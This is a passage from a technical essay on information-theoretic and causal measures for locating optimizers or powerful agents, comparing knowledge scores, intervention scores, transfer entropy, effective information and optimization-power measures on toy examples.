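To search a slice with no such list, somebody has to decide how large a region can be. Adding cells to a region never lowers its mutual information with the future, so without a limit the whole slice always scores highest. One remedy is to score regions by bits per unit of volume. Suppose the controller takes up 20 cells, the volcano 200 and the record 2. Their scores are then 0.1, 0.01 and 1 bit per cell, so the record ranks first. Inside the controller, the two cells that store the goal also score 1 bit per cell, while the other 18, which set the valley, score 0 because they are the same whatever the goal is. This score could help someone find where a system stores its goal, but it is a poor way to find the system itself, because it leaves out all of the machinery and ranks a small copy above a bulky original.

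Regions can also be too small. In *Noise Simplifies*, the researcher John Wentworth imagines a long list of random numbers from 1 to 10 and asks whether their sum is odd or even. Someone who knows every number can work out the answer, but someone missing even one learns nothing about it from the rest. He argues that, similarly, the flap of one butterfly's wings may change a hurricane's path but tells a forecaster nothing unless she knows what all the other butterflies are doing. This is an advantage of scoring regions by knowledge, because the air molecule that could set off a storm if A nudged it scores practically zero.

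The score also depends on the horizon. Suppose the wind has a 10% chance each year of scrambling the ash, while the controller restores its own pattern every year. For a bet on the valleys one year after the eruption, the volcano scores 0.68 and the controller 0.75. At 20 years, the volcano scores 0.09 and the controller still scores 0.75. A distant horizon therefore raises the relative score of things that protect their results from disturbance, as optimizers often do, but it does the same for anything durable. The record would keep its score as long as the controller did, and so would a volcano that left solid rock instead of ash.

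Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is a general result about this. On the page *Uncharitable Summary*, he explains it by comparing the world to the children's game of whispering a message down a line. Over enough steps, any information that isn't passed on almost perfectly at almost every step disappears. Knowing the positions of the molecules in a closed box of gas soon stops helping us predict where they will be later, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. A searcher who looks far enough ahead will therefore find that most regions score zero.

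This depends on leaving something out of "the future". If F is the complete physical state at some later time, and the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, then F determines everything about the earlier slice. Every region's score is then its own entropy, however far ahead the searcher looks, so a kettle of boiling water scores higher than the laptop next to it. Looking at a whole period, such as a weekend, instead of a single moment doesn't help. Choi shows that when the thing to be forecast is the complete state, the period contains no more information about the measurements than its first moment does.

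So the searcher needs a list of the facts about the future that count. Armstrong and Levinstein propose such a list for measuring an AI's impact, under the heading "Twenty billion questions". It would contain millions or billions of broad and varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They exclude anything too directly connected with the AI, such as its electricity consumption. The knowledge test needs a similar exclusion, because anything that stays the same predicts itself. For example, a one-terabyte disk of random digits, left untouched, carries 8 trillion bits of information about what will be on that disk next year.

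The choice of list can change the ranking considerably. Weather forecasters have an unusually clear idea of what they want to predict, and they have tested targeting in field campaigns. Majumdar (2016) reviews this work in *A Review of Targeted Observations*. *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (2026) summarises him as concluding that targeted observations can help, but that how much depends strongly on how one measures the forecast's success, as well as on the forecasting model and the particular case. Someone searching for an unknown optimizer knows much less about what to predict.

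### When everyone already knows the goal

The main flaw in the knowledge test remains even if the searcher gets all of these choices right. Suppose the evaluator learns, before she scores anything, that the controller's goal is pattern 3. The controller will still overwrite all eight cells of its valley, but she has nothing left to learn from it. The volcano now comes first, because the controller's score falls from 2 bits to 0 in version (a) and from 0.75 to 0 in version (b), and in version (c) A has no reason to mention the controller.

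This follows because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, and the entropy of something the evaluator already knows is zero. The score is also low when she is nearly certain. If she is 97% sure that the goal is pattern 3 and gives 1% to each of the others, the controller scores 0.24 bits, and learning its goal raises her expected payoff by only 0.03. The score depends on both the evaluator's ignorance and the region's importance, so it can be low because either is low.

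Armstrong could fairly reply that this hardly matters in a search if the evaluator knows only what the searcher knows, because nobody needs help to find an AI they already know about. But Armstrong expects A's message to include the existence of an enemy agent, and it would do so only if the active copy didn't already know about the enemy. A copy with a realistic picture of the world would already know about a famous AI and its famous goal, so it would gain more from a message about something else. The searcher's list of important surprises would then leave out the most powerful optimizer.

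One could try to repair the score by making the evaluator forget what she knows about each region before scoring it. The controller would regain its 2 bits, but so would a volcano that everyone knows is in the fourth of its four states. In the real world, the Sun would probably score highest, since an evaluator who had forgotten whether it would shine tomorrow would badly need to find out. The searcher would also have to choose which states the evaluator considers possible after forgetting the true one, and nothing in the slice determines that choice.

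Another possible repair is based on Armstrong and Levinstein's impact formula, which uses the set of background facts that makes the AI's presence matter most, rather than anyone's actual knowledge. A searcher could likewise give each region the highest score it gets under any background knowledge. The controller would recover its 2 bits, because some states of knowledge don't include its goal. But many things that should score zero would also get positive scores. Each number on Wentworth's list determines whether the sum is odd or even once all the others are known, and learning about any one butterfly is informative to someone who knows about all the rest. The searcher would have to limit the background facts to broad ones, which again means choosing what counts.

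If the controller's goal were pattern 1 instead of pattern 3, the valley would end up different, however much the evaluator knows. Neither repair uses this fact, even though it is the most obvious one about the controller and distinguishes it from the record, whose contents don't affect the valley.

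## Scoring a region by what changing it would do

The intervention test scores a region by how much the future would change if someone set the region's state from outside.

Armstrong's phrase was "most valuable to change", so the most literal version of the test applies Poole and Mackworth's value of control to a region:

score(X) = max over x and a of E(U | a, do(X = x)) − max over a of E(U | a),

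where x runs over the states the evaluator could put the region in and a over her other choices. Suppose she gets 1 if pattern 1 appears in the first valley and 0 otherwise. Learning the controller's goal is worth nothing to her because she can't act on it. Setting the goal raises her expected result from 0.25 to 1, so the controller scores 0.75. If she already knows the goal is pattern 3, she expects 0 and control is worth even more, 1. The record scores 0 either way.

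But if the known goal is pattern 1, the controller also scores 0, because it is already doing what she wants. This would rarely matter to Armstrong's resource-gathering evaluator, which has rivals almost everywhere, but the evaluator would overlook an AI that happened to be working on its behalf.

A searcher can avoid this by measuring the change itself, whether or not anyone wants it. One way is to keep the rest of the slice, r, exactly as it is, change only the region from x to x′, and count the facts about the future that come out differently:

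one-change score = d( F(x, r), F(x′, r) ).

The other is to set the region at random and ask how much the setting reveals about the future to someone who doesn't know the rest of the slice:

random-setting score = I(X̂; F), where F is the future that follows from do(X = X̂).

The hat marks a state drawn at random instead of set by the region's usual causes. In the toy world, the same things matter under both scores. Changing the controller's goal changes one valley, changing the volcano's state changes the other, and changing the record changes neither. When all four states are equally likely in the draw, the random-setting scores in bits are as follows.

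| Region | Knowledge score | Knowledge score when the goal is already known | Random-setting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Volcano | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Record | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Valley cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This method rules out the record because a randomly set record no longer matches the controller's goal. The controller still scores 2 bits, however widely known its goal is. But the volcano scores the same, and a more careful account of causation wouldn't change that, because changing the volcano's state really would change the ash.

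*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines a closely related quantity, causal entropy, as the average uncertainty that remains about one variable after someone sets another. Unlike mutual information, causal entropy has a direction. If setting X changes the uncertainty about Y, setting Y can't change the uncertainty about X.

The random-setting score gives the famous controller the correct value of 2 bits. It starts from the 4 bits of uncertainty about the future when the goal is drawn at random, and subtracts the 2 bits that remain once the new goal is known. It would be easy to start instead from the uncertainty when the current goal is known, but that is also 2 bits, all from the volcano, so the score would be 0 and would miss the controller again.

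### One molecule of air

The two scores differ completely for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction. At that rate, an error of a nanometre would become about a metre after 30 collisions. The error grows faster when the balls travel further between collisions, because each collision multiplies it by roughly the distance travelled divided by the radius of a ball. If that ratio is 30, seven collisions multiply an error by about 22 billion. The gravity of a player standing on one side of the table instead of the other would then be enough to change which balls hit each other.

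Each air molecule collides with others billions of times a second, so moving one soon changes the paths of its neighbours and eventually the weather. If the searcher looks far enough ahead, all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ molecules in the atmosphere therefore count as important under the one-change score. The score then does not distinguish a superintelligent AI from them.

The molecule's random-setting score is close to zero, because someone who sets its position without knowing where the other molecules are can't forecast the weather any better than before. The molecule is like one number on Wentworth's long list. Changing that number by 1 always changes whether the sum is odd or even, but someone who sets it without knowing the others still can't tell which the sum will be.

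There is also a limit on how many regions can score well at once. If the regions vary independently, then

I(X̂₁; F) + I(X̂₂; F) + … + I(X̂ₙ; F) ≤ H(F).

If a weather report contained a million bits, the molecules would average at most 10⁻³⁸ bits each. The one-change score has no such limit, so every molecule can get the maximum score.

This difference can help separate the controller from the volcano. Suppose the volcano contains a hundred gas bubbles, each in a state numbered 0 to 3, and the ash pattern depends on the remainder when their total is divided by four. Changing any one bubble changes the ash, so each bubble's one-change score is as high as the controller's. Each bubble's random-setting score is 0, and only all hundred together score 2 bits. The controller's 2 bits come from the two cells that store its goal. A search through small regions would find those cells and miss the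 volcano. But it would also find the valve on a dam, because a small region can have large effects without optimizing anything.

The random-setting score gives these results because it assumes the evaluator doesn't know the states of the other bubbles. If she knew the states of 99 bubbles, she could choose the ash pattern by setting the last one, so she would value that bubble as highly as the whole volcano. Armstrong had the same problem in mind when he worried that his evaluator might be too good at predicting physical events.

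### Effects that survive a distance

Wentworth has a less arbitrary reason for ignoring molecules. In 2022 he began to think of agents as things that optimize at a distance.

He describes the world as a causal graph, in which arrows run from each event to the events it directly affects. Anyone can cut the graph in two, call one side the agent, and call the arrows that leave it actions, but this counts every collision between a molecule in a person's hair and the air as one of her actions. The boundary is also hard to place, since a driver may think of the whole car as herself. Worst of all, someone could draw the boundary around a rock and say that the rock wants to do whatever it does.

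Wentworth's solution is to count only effects on things many steps away in the graph. His Telephone Theorem implies that few effects get that far. The theorem applies to a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, where each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can't rise as n grows or fall below zero, so it must level off. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states that M₂ carries as much information about M₀ as M₁ does exactly when any two values of M₁ and M₂ that can occur together imply the same probabilities for M₀.

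Most steps don't meet this condition. Suppose one bit passes down a line and each step has a 1% chance of flipping it. After one step, the bit carries 0.92 bits of information about its original value. After 10 steps it carries 0.56, and after 100 it carries 0.013.

But a message can survive even if no copy of it is perfect. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of an original piece, then two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a small error, but the number of strings doubles each time, so the errors largely cancel and the average length remains a good estimate of the original length.

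He defines an agent's actions as the information that leaves it and is preserved over a long distance, and its observations as the information that reaches it from far away. Under this definition, the collisions between hair and air molecules matter at a distance only through summaries such as temperature and pressure. The exact location of the agent's boundary also matters much less, because the same preserved information has to cross every layer between the agent and its target. He compares an agent to a phased array, in which many small antennas coordinate their waves so that the combined signal travels far.

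For the intervention test, this means replacing F with a summary of the distant future. The one problem is deciding how distant that future should be. Wentworth acknowledges in the interview that the theorem is about limits and doesn't measure distance, so a searcher can't use it to decide where to stop.

The rock does poorly under this definition. It may "optimize" its own movements, but if someone throws it into a room, the room stays much the same. One could object that any goal about distant things can be rewritten as a goal about nearby ones. If u is the value of a distant outcome X, then

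u′(A) = E[ u(X) | do(A) ]

gives a value to each action A, and an agent that maximises u′ will also maximise the expected value of u. Wentworth replies that the reverse isn't generally possible. Practically any system optimizes something about its own actions, but that needn't amount to optimizing anything far away. This seems right, although he left for later the job of showing that some systems really do optimize at a distance and others don't.

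Bacteria are a harder case. *E. coli* keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it is rising, and tumbles into a new random direction when the concentration falls. The sugar it responds to is at its own surface, so a reader asked what was distant about it. Wentworth answered that bacteria optimize their own future state, which is distant in time. But a rock's future state is just as distant, and a rock stays much the same over time. He says the rock lacks robustness, meaning that its optimization doesn't hold up when its surroundings change, and that his account doesn't yet cover this condition.

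The same reader imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, and asked whether the boundary should go around both of them. Wentworth said his account wasn't meant to settle that. The random-setting score gives an odd answer. Setting the rock's state changes which buttons the person presses, so the rock scores like the two cells that hold the controller's goal. That score is useful to someone who wants to change what the pair does, but it doesn't show that the rock is the optimizer.

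A third objection was that the antenna picture leaves out loops, in which an agent and its environment repeatedly act on each other. Wentworth agreed that a model of agents needs influence in both directions and thought it would be easy to add, but he didn't add it. Loops are a problem for the intervention scores too. Setting the controller's goal once shows that the valley follows the goal, but not what the controller would do if somebody disturbed the valley.

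Wentworth accepts missing an agent whose goals and effects are all nearby. He says he probably wouldn't care about such an agent, because it would stay in its tiny corner of the universe. Armstrong made much the same choice when he looked only for powerful agents. Looking only at distant effects doesn't rule out the volcano, however, because a large eruption can leave ash in polar ice that scientists can still identify centuries later.

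### Established measures of influence

A searcher could score regions using any of several existing measures of influence. These measures differ in whether they involve intervening on the system, which states they try, and what they hold fixed. These differences would change what the searcher finds.

*Transfer entropy* involves no intervention. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, wanted to separate information that passes between two systems from information they share because of a common history or input. His measure is

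T(J → I) = I(next state of I; past of J | past of I),

or how much J's past helps to predict I's next state for someone who already knows I's past. He applied it to a sleeping patient with apnea and found a stronger flow from heart rate to breathing than the reverse. He added that both could be responding to a common external trigger.

The record's contents predict the valley's next pattern better than the valley's past does, so transfer entropy gives the record 2 bits, the same as the controller. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) says that transfer entropy measures observed correlation, not direct effect. Schreiber suggests also conditioning on any known common cause. Conditioning on the controller reduces the record's score to 0, but conditioning on the record also reduces the controller's score to 0, so the searcher has to know in advance which of them is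 the cause.

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example where transfer entropy fails to detect an influence. One variable starts at 0 and the other at 1, and each copies the other at every step, so both alternate forever. Each variable's own past is enough to predict its next value, so the transfer entropy is 0, even though each variable completely determines the other's next value.

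This failure is especially bad for finding optimizers. A controller that has kept its valley in pattern 3 for years also scores 0, because the valley's past already predicts pattern 3. Transfer entropy is highest for sources that help predict what the target's own past does not. In grids like the Game of Life, these are moving patterns such as gliders, which *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) describes as the dominant carriers of information. Someone who used transfer entropy to look for a controller would probably find the patterns that carry its signals instead.

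Transfer entropy has a problem even as a way to find messengers, according to *Information Flows?* (2015), because it attributes influences that can't be localised to a single source. For example, suppose a cell is on at the next step exactly when it and its neighbour currently differ. With random starting values, the transfer entropy from the neighbour to the cell is 1 bit, although the neighbour's state doesn't help predict the cell's next state unless one also knows the cell's current state.

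*Information flow* is Ay and Polani's alternative. They compare it to putting dye in a river and seeing where the dye turns up downstream. In the simplest case the formula is

I(A → B) = Σ p(a) p(b | do(a)) log₂ [ p(b | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b | do(a′)) ],

where the outer sum runs over a and b, and the one in the denominator over a′. This is the random-setting score with each state of A drawn as often as it occurs naturally. With the right variables held fixed, it gives 1 bit for the two variables that copy each other. It gives 0 for a pair that alternate because each inverts its own value, although the two pairs look identical to an observer.

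In the toy world, information flow gives the right scores of 2, 2 and 0 as long as the four goals are equally likely. If the goal is always pattern 3, every draw is also pattern 3, and the famous controller scores 0 again. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, raise the same objection to using natural frequencies. A light switch's power over the bulb would depend on how often people used it. Information flow therefore favours things that are both influential and changeable over things that are just as influential but rarely change.

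The result also depends on what the searcher holds fixed. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two variables X and Y copy the same coin toss W, and a fourth variable, Z, is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. Since they never differ, Z is always 0, and changing W has no effect on it. But if the searcher holds Y fixed, changing W does change Z, and the information flow from W to Z is 1 bit. A searcher who holds everything else fixed can therefore find influences that never operate in practice.

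*Causal strength*, from Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, scores a connection instead of a region. They imagine cutting the wire from X to Y and feeding the loose end with random values that have the usual frequencies of X. In bits, the strength of the connection is

C(X → Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [ P(y | x, z) / Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ],

where z stands for Y's other causes. Their example is a vaccine that works less well in elderly people, who are also keener to have it. Cutting the connection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention, and seeing how the pattern of infections changes. In the coin example, the wire from X to Z has a strength of 1 bit, because Z would be 1 half of the time if someone cut the wire.

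However, this measure also gives the famous controller 0, because the usual value at the loose end is always pattern 3. Janzing and colleagues recognize the general problem and distinguish factual influence from potential influence. Potential influence is the channel capacity, the highest score that any choice of frequencies for X could produce. They prefer factual influence because the effects of rare states are hard to estimate from limited data. A searcher with a complete physical description doesn't have this problem and should use potential influence, which is 2 bits for the controller whatever its goal.

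A searcher who tested parts one at a time would also miss the optimizers best protected by backups. Suppose the controller keeps its goal in three places and follows the majority. Cutting one connection changes nothing, so each scores 0, although cutting all three would leave the valley to chance. Janzing and colleagues note that a set of connections can be strong even when each one has zero strength.

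When there are no backups, the opposite problem arises. If the goal passes through a cable on its way to the valley, the cable scores as highly as the controller. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) argues more generally that the usual measures of indirect effects don't distinguish information a node generates from information it inherits. A ranking by causal strength would put every reliable relay as high as whatever sends it instructions.

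*Effective information* tries all states equally often. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, use it to compare descriptions of a system at different scales:

EI = I(X̂; next state), with every state of X̂ equally likely.

This gives the controller 2 bits even if its goal never changes. The score is high when each state has a predictable result and different states have different results. It can also rise when someone describes the system more coarsely. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to a random one of those three, while state 4 always leads back to itself. The effective information is 0.81 bits. If we combine the first three into a single state, each of the two resulting states always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

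Hoel says in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) that this kind of result offers a way to claim that descriptions in terms of agents are "really real". Aaronson objects in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the probabilities of the coarse states should follow from those of the fine ones. In the four-state example, this gives the combined state a probability of 75% and brings the score back to 0.81 bits, so the whole gain came from testing state 4 twice as often at the coarse scale. Comolatti and Hoel respond to doubts of this kind by showing that coarse descriptions can score higher on more than a dozen measures, under several choices of which states to try. This makes the effect seem less like a quirk of one measure, but it doesn't show that agents are found at the highest-scoring scale.

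*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, assumes that it is, at least for systems under selection. It proposes finding the scale with the most effective information and then looking for clusters with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. It defines a subsystem's causal power as I(Future; A) / H(Future), and describes this as the fraction of the future that A determines. But this is the knowledge score divided by a constant, so in the toy world the record would count as determining half of the future even while it sits in a drawer.

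A deeper problem is that effective information is low when different states lead to the same result, and an optimizing system goes to the same small target from many starting points. If a robot gets the ball to the bottom of the valley from everywhere, the ball's starting position carries 0 bits about where it ends up. Systems that keep their states distinct score highest, so a large, reliable memory would score very high.

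### What it means to set a region of physics

The controller was easy to set because only its goal changed, and the goal had four possible values. A region of real physics is a volume of matter. To set it, we imagine a time slice with different contents in that volume and everything else unchanged, and then let the laws of physics run. We therefore have to choose which contents to try.

The test would fail if it allowed every possible arrangement of matter, because a random draw from all of them replaces whatever was in the region, and the score no longer depends on what was there. An empty cupboard would score the same as a cupboard in the same place with a computer in it, and almost every draw would fill either with hot gas. The value of control would also fail, since the evaluator could turn the empty cupboard into a bomb or a loyal robot. Armstrong's evaluator could likewise create a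 servant in an idle data centre when it was able to flip enough bits.

Comolatti and Hoel illustrate the problem with the example of a plant that dies because a friend forgot to water it. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, but few people would blame her. If we try every possibility equally often, we treat her visit as just as likely as the friend's. They recommend trying only states close to the actual one. If the actual state is 001 and the limit is one flipped bit, we try 001, 101, 011 and 000, each a quarter of the time.

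This is much better for detection, because the score depends on what is in the region. Flipping a few bits in a computer's memory can give it a different goal, while moving a few atoms in an empty cupboard has no predictable effect. But what counts as close depends on the description. Changing goal 1 to goal 2 might take one flip in one code and two in another, and Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge that their bit-flip measure may be sensitive to arbitrary labels. A computer that corrects memory errors would also score 0, because it would undo the flips.

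*A Law of Emergence* (2025) warns that a badly chosen intervention may reveal more about the probe than about the system. It fixes a large-scale quantity, such as the average over a block of cells, and makes everything smaller as random as possible. This suits a gas, where the small details hardly matter, but fixing only the average temperature of a laptop and randomising the rest would destroy the laptop being tested.

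Another option is to include only changes that somebody could make. *Causal Geometry* (2020) treats effective information as a match between how a system behaves and what an experimenter can do to it. For a suspect computer, the list of changes might include cutting the power, editing a file and typing a command. Such a list is sensible, but writing it requires some idea of what the region contains, which is what the searcher was trying to find out.

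How often the experimenter tries each setting matters even when the list of settings is right. Suppose a computer shuts down if someone enters one particular 40-bit code. An experimenter who enters codes at random will almost never hit it, so her score is about 0.00000000004 bits. If she knows the code and enters it half the time, the score is 1 bit. Channel capacity gives the higher figure automatically, and empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can control its surroundings, uses capacity for a similar purpose.

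Even channel capacity measures only how many different futures someone can select, not how much those futures matter. A launch button with two positions can score at most 1 bit, whatever it launches, while a television station's schedule could easily score thousands. The value of control would rank the button higher, but only for an evaluator who cares what it launches.

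## Measures of how far outcomes are narrowed

The intervention scores are high when a region could lead to many different futures. But optimizers such as the carpenter and the chess program are often easier to recognize by how few futures they allow. Rival measures therefore estimate how improbable the result would have been without the optimizer.

### Improbability in bits

The best-known version comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He ranks the possible outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them, and counts how many are at least as good as the outcome x that happened:

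bits(x) = −log₂ ( outcomes at least as good as x / all outcomes ).

Getting the second best of eight outcomes earns 2 bits, because 2/8 is 2⁻². Outcomes are rarely all equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a probability:

OP(x) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P₀ is the baseline, meaning the probabilities in some comparison case. An action's score is the average of OP over the outcomes it might lead to.

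Suppose a room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy by the evening without a robot, and someone builds a robot that tidies it. The robot scores 11 bits, since 2,048 is 2¹¹. The score measures how unlikely a tidy room was without the robot, so it would still be 11 bits if the owner had read every line of the program and was certain the robot would succeed, whereas the robot would then score 0 under the knowledge test.

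We can also do without the ranking and compare entropies:

narrowing = H(F in the baseline) − H(F with the region in place).

In the toy world, each valley has eight random cells, so a valley left alone has 8 bits of uncertainty. The controller limits its valley to four equally likely patterns, which leaves 2 bits, so it narrows the outcome by 6 bits. The volcano does the same to the other valley. If the evaluator knows that the controller's goal is pattern 3, no uncertainty remains and the narrowing is 8 bits.

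| Region | Knowledge score | Narrowing | Knowledge score when the goal is already known | Narrowing when the goal is already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Volcano | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Record | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures can therefore disagree completely about an optimizer whose goal is well known. For the controller they always add up to 8 bits, so anything the evaluator learns about its goal in advance lowers the knowledge score and raises the narrowing score by the same amount. If she is 97% sure of pattern 3, the knowledge score is 0.24 bits and the narrowing score is 7.76 bits. Narrowing also rules out the record, because the valley turns out the same without it. But the volcano still scores the same as the controller, and it would also score 8 bits if the evaluator knew its state.

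Yudkowsky's ranking depends on preferences, which a volcano doesn't have, but a searcher has to infer preferences from what happens. That makes it easy to choose preferences that fit the outcome. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses would count as 30 bits of optimization by a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that talk of a mind has to shorten the description of what happens. Stating the wanted sequence takes 30 bits and saves 30, so the description gets no shorter, whereas "it wants to win at chess" is short and helps predict thousands of games. There also mustn't be a better description that avoids talk of optimization, as there is for a two-headed coin, which always comes up heads because both sides are heads.

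This would probably exclude the volcano, but Yudkowsky concedes that the criterion is more about what the observer knows than about the physics. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as a collection of moving parts, without considering what the human wanted, so a searcher who is better at physics would find fewer optimizers by this criterion.

Another objection, from a commenter, is that a high score can be evidence against the presence of an optimizer. If any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none is present, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

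The ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to correct this by measuring each outcome's utility u from the worst outcome on the list, and asking what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

OPᵤ(x) = −log₂ [ Σ P₀(y)(u(y) − u_min) over y at least as good as x / Σ P₀(y)(u(y) − u_min) over all y ].

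Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 5 and 10. The best outcome accounts for 10 of the 15 units of value and scores 0.58 bits. The second best scores 0 bits, and would still score 0 if it were worth 9.99. The proposal was supposed to give the second-best outcome more credit when it is nearly as good as the best, so it fails at its purpose here.

Adding an impossible outcome to the list also changes the score. If that outcome is worth −1,000, the best result earns 1.58 bits instead of 0.58. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recognizes this sensitivity as a flaw, but it says the score falls toward zero, when the formula makes it rise toward Yudkowsky's original figure.

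The post also considers a translation by Wentworth, in which an outcome with utility u gets a probability proportional to 2ᵘ. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code based on those probabilities. But because each unit of utility becomes one bit, multiplying every utility by ten would multiply the amount of optimization by ten, even though it changes no decision.

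Scott Garrabrant later suggested giving credit only for the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would have produced an equally good result. If only tidiness counts, a robot that tidies the room and repaints the house gets credit only for the tidying. This measure sensibly ignores wasted effort, but it still requires a baseline.

### Compared with what?

The tidying robot's score of 11 bits depends on what would have happened without it. If a housemate would have tidied the room half the time, the robot would score 1 bit for the same work.

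*Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* illustrates the problem with an asteroid whose collision with Earth astronomers can predict years in advance. If the baseline is their forecast, the collision is certain and the asteroid scores 0. If the baseline is an asteroid that could land anywhere on Earth, the chance of hitting a particular 100 square kilometres is about 1 in 5 million, which gives 22 bits. A commenter preferred a baseline without the asteroid, where the collision is impossible and the score is therefore infinite.

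The forecast gives the most sensible answer about the asteroid, but it fails for people. The post points out that a sufficiently powerful predictor wouldn't have been surprised when Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX succeeded, so Musk would score 0 as well. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader found it odd that learning how an agent works should make its results count as less optimized. Another replied that Yudkowsky's baseline needn't match the observer's beliefs, because the measure is how surprised she would be if she thought no optimizer was present. A further reply objected that nothing would ever be an optimizer to someone who knows everything.

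A baseline without the optimizer avoids that result, but it requires a deliberately false model of the world in which only the optimizer is missing. That model is easy to construct for someone who already knows where the optimizer is, but someone still searching for it faces the same difficulty as in making an evaluator forget what she knows. A third reader thought that finding the right default distribution was "the entire problem".

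A searcher with a complete physical description could instead remove each region in turn and run the laws of physics forward. In a deterministic world, this gives a single outcome each time. The room stays untidy without the robot, so the baseline chance of a tidy room is 0 and the robot's score is infinite. To get a finite number like 11 bits, the searcher has to blur the description on purpose, and the number depends on how she blurs it. For example, the toy controller's score of 8 bits was calculated for an evaluator who didn't know the cells' starting states. If she does know them, a valley left alone has no uncertainty and a controller with an unknown goal adds 2 bits, so the narrowing is −2 bits.

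It also matters what replaces the region. Take the controller with the known goal again, and suppose the starting cells are unknown:

- Compared with no controller, the narrowing is 8 bits.
- Compared with a controller whose goal is random, it is 2 bits.
- Compared with a frozen controller, which repeats the same actions whatever happens around it, the narrowing is 0, because this controller never looks at its valley anyway.

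A volcano in a known state gets the same three scores.

Comparing outcomes with and without an object can also mislead in both directions. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan had earlier pointed out that a bottle cap keeps water in a small space, and that the water could go anywhere without it. If a litre of water would otherwise evaporate into a room 65,000 times the size of the bottle, the cap narrows each molecule's position by about 16 bits. For some 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, the total is roughly 5 × 10²⁶ bits, compared with 11 bits for the tidying robot.

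Filan (2024), in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, adds a case in which a real optimizer fails the test. He imagines playing Go, choosing his moves carefully to win. Without his knowledge, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he dies or starts to play badly. If Filan would win 80% of the time and Shin 99%, removing Filan improves his side's chances, even though he is trying to win. By Yudkowsky's formula, with the game without Filan as the baseline, his win counts as about 0.01 bits of optimization.

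A commenter replied that if Filan's goal was for his side to win by any means, then keeping Shin out of the game was a failure to optimize, but that Filan might instead have wanted to win by himself. This is fair, but the first reading faults Filan for not using someone he didn't know was there, and the second makes the optimization score reasonable only by changing the goal.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, another of Dovetail's pages, avoids baselines by not measuring how much a system optimizes. It requires only an ordering of the world's states, and counts a system as optimizing if it moves up that ordering over time. The states it reaches don't have to be improbable or preferred by anyone. However, an ordering alone isn't enough to compare how strongly two systems optimize. That typically requires more structure, such as probabilities, which someone has to choose. Dovetail's *Optimization*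 reserves the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives the robot 11 bits whether it takes an hour or a month.

### Targets, livers and bottle caps

*The ground of optimization*, by Flint, defines an optimizing system by its recovery from disturbance rather than by the improbability of its outcomes. The system's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which it reaches its target set.

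One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program takes longer but still gives the right answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if changed this way. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, but with the step size in his code it is smaller, because a guess of −1 leads to −√2 and a guess of 100 makes the numbers grow without limit. A searcher would have to find the edges of a basin by trying different starting points.

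A bottle cap fails this definition because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. It also fails because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A satellite fails for a similar reason, since after a push it stays in its new orbit.

Flint describes optimizing systems by three further properties:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but perhaps not if someone changes its memory.
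- Duality is how far we can separate the part that optimizes from the part that gets optimized. A robot moving a vase has a lot of duality, while a tree has none.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it just as good at reaching it. A few changes to the robot's memory would make it take the vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different part of the valley.

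Duality is the property that a searcher needs, but Flint doubts that it is generally available. Filan asks whether the liver is an optimizer with the goal of making money, since someone working to make money would have less in the bank if she lost her liver. Flint replies that the person and the economy around her form an optimizing system and that the liver is necessary for it, but that the question of whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing has no answer. He compares it to asking whether a car's fuel pump is the true "engine of locomotion".

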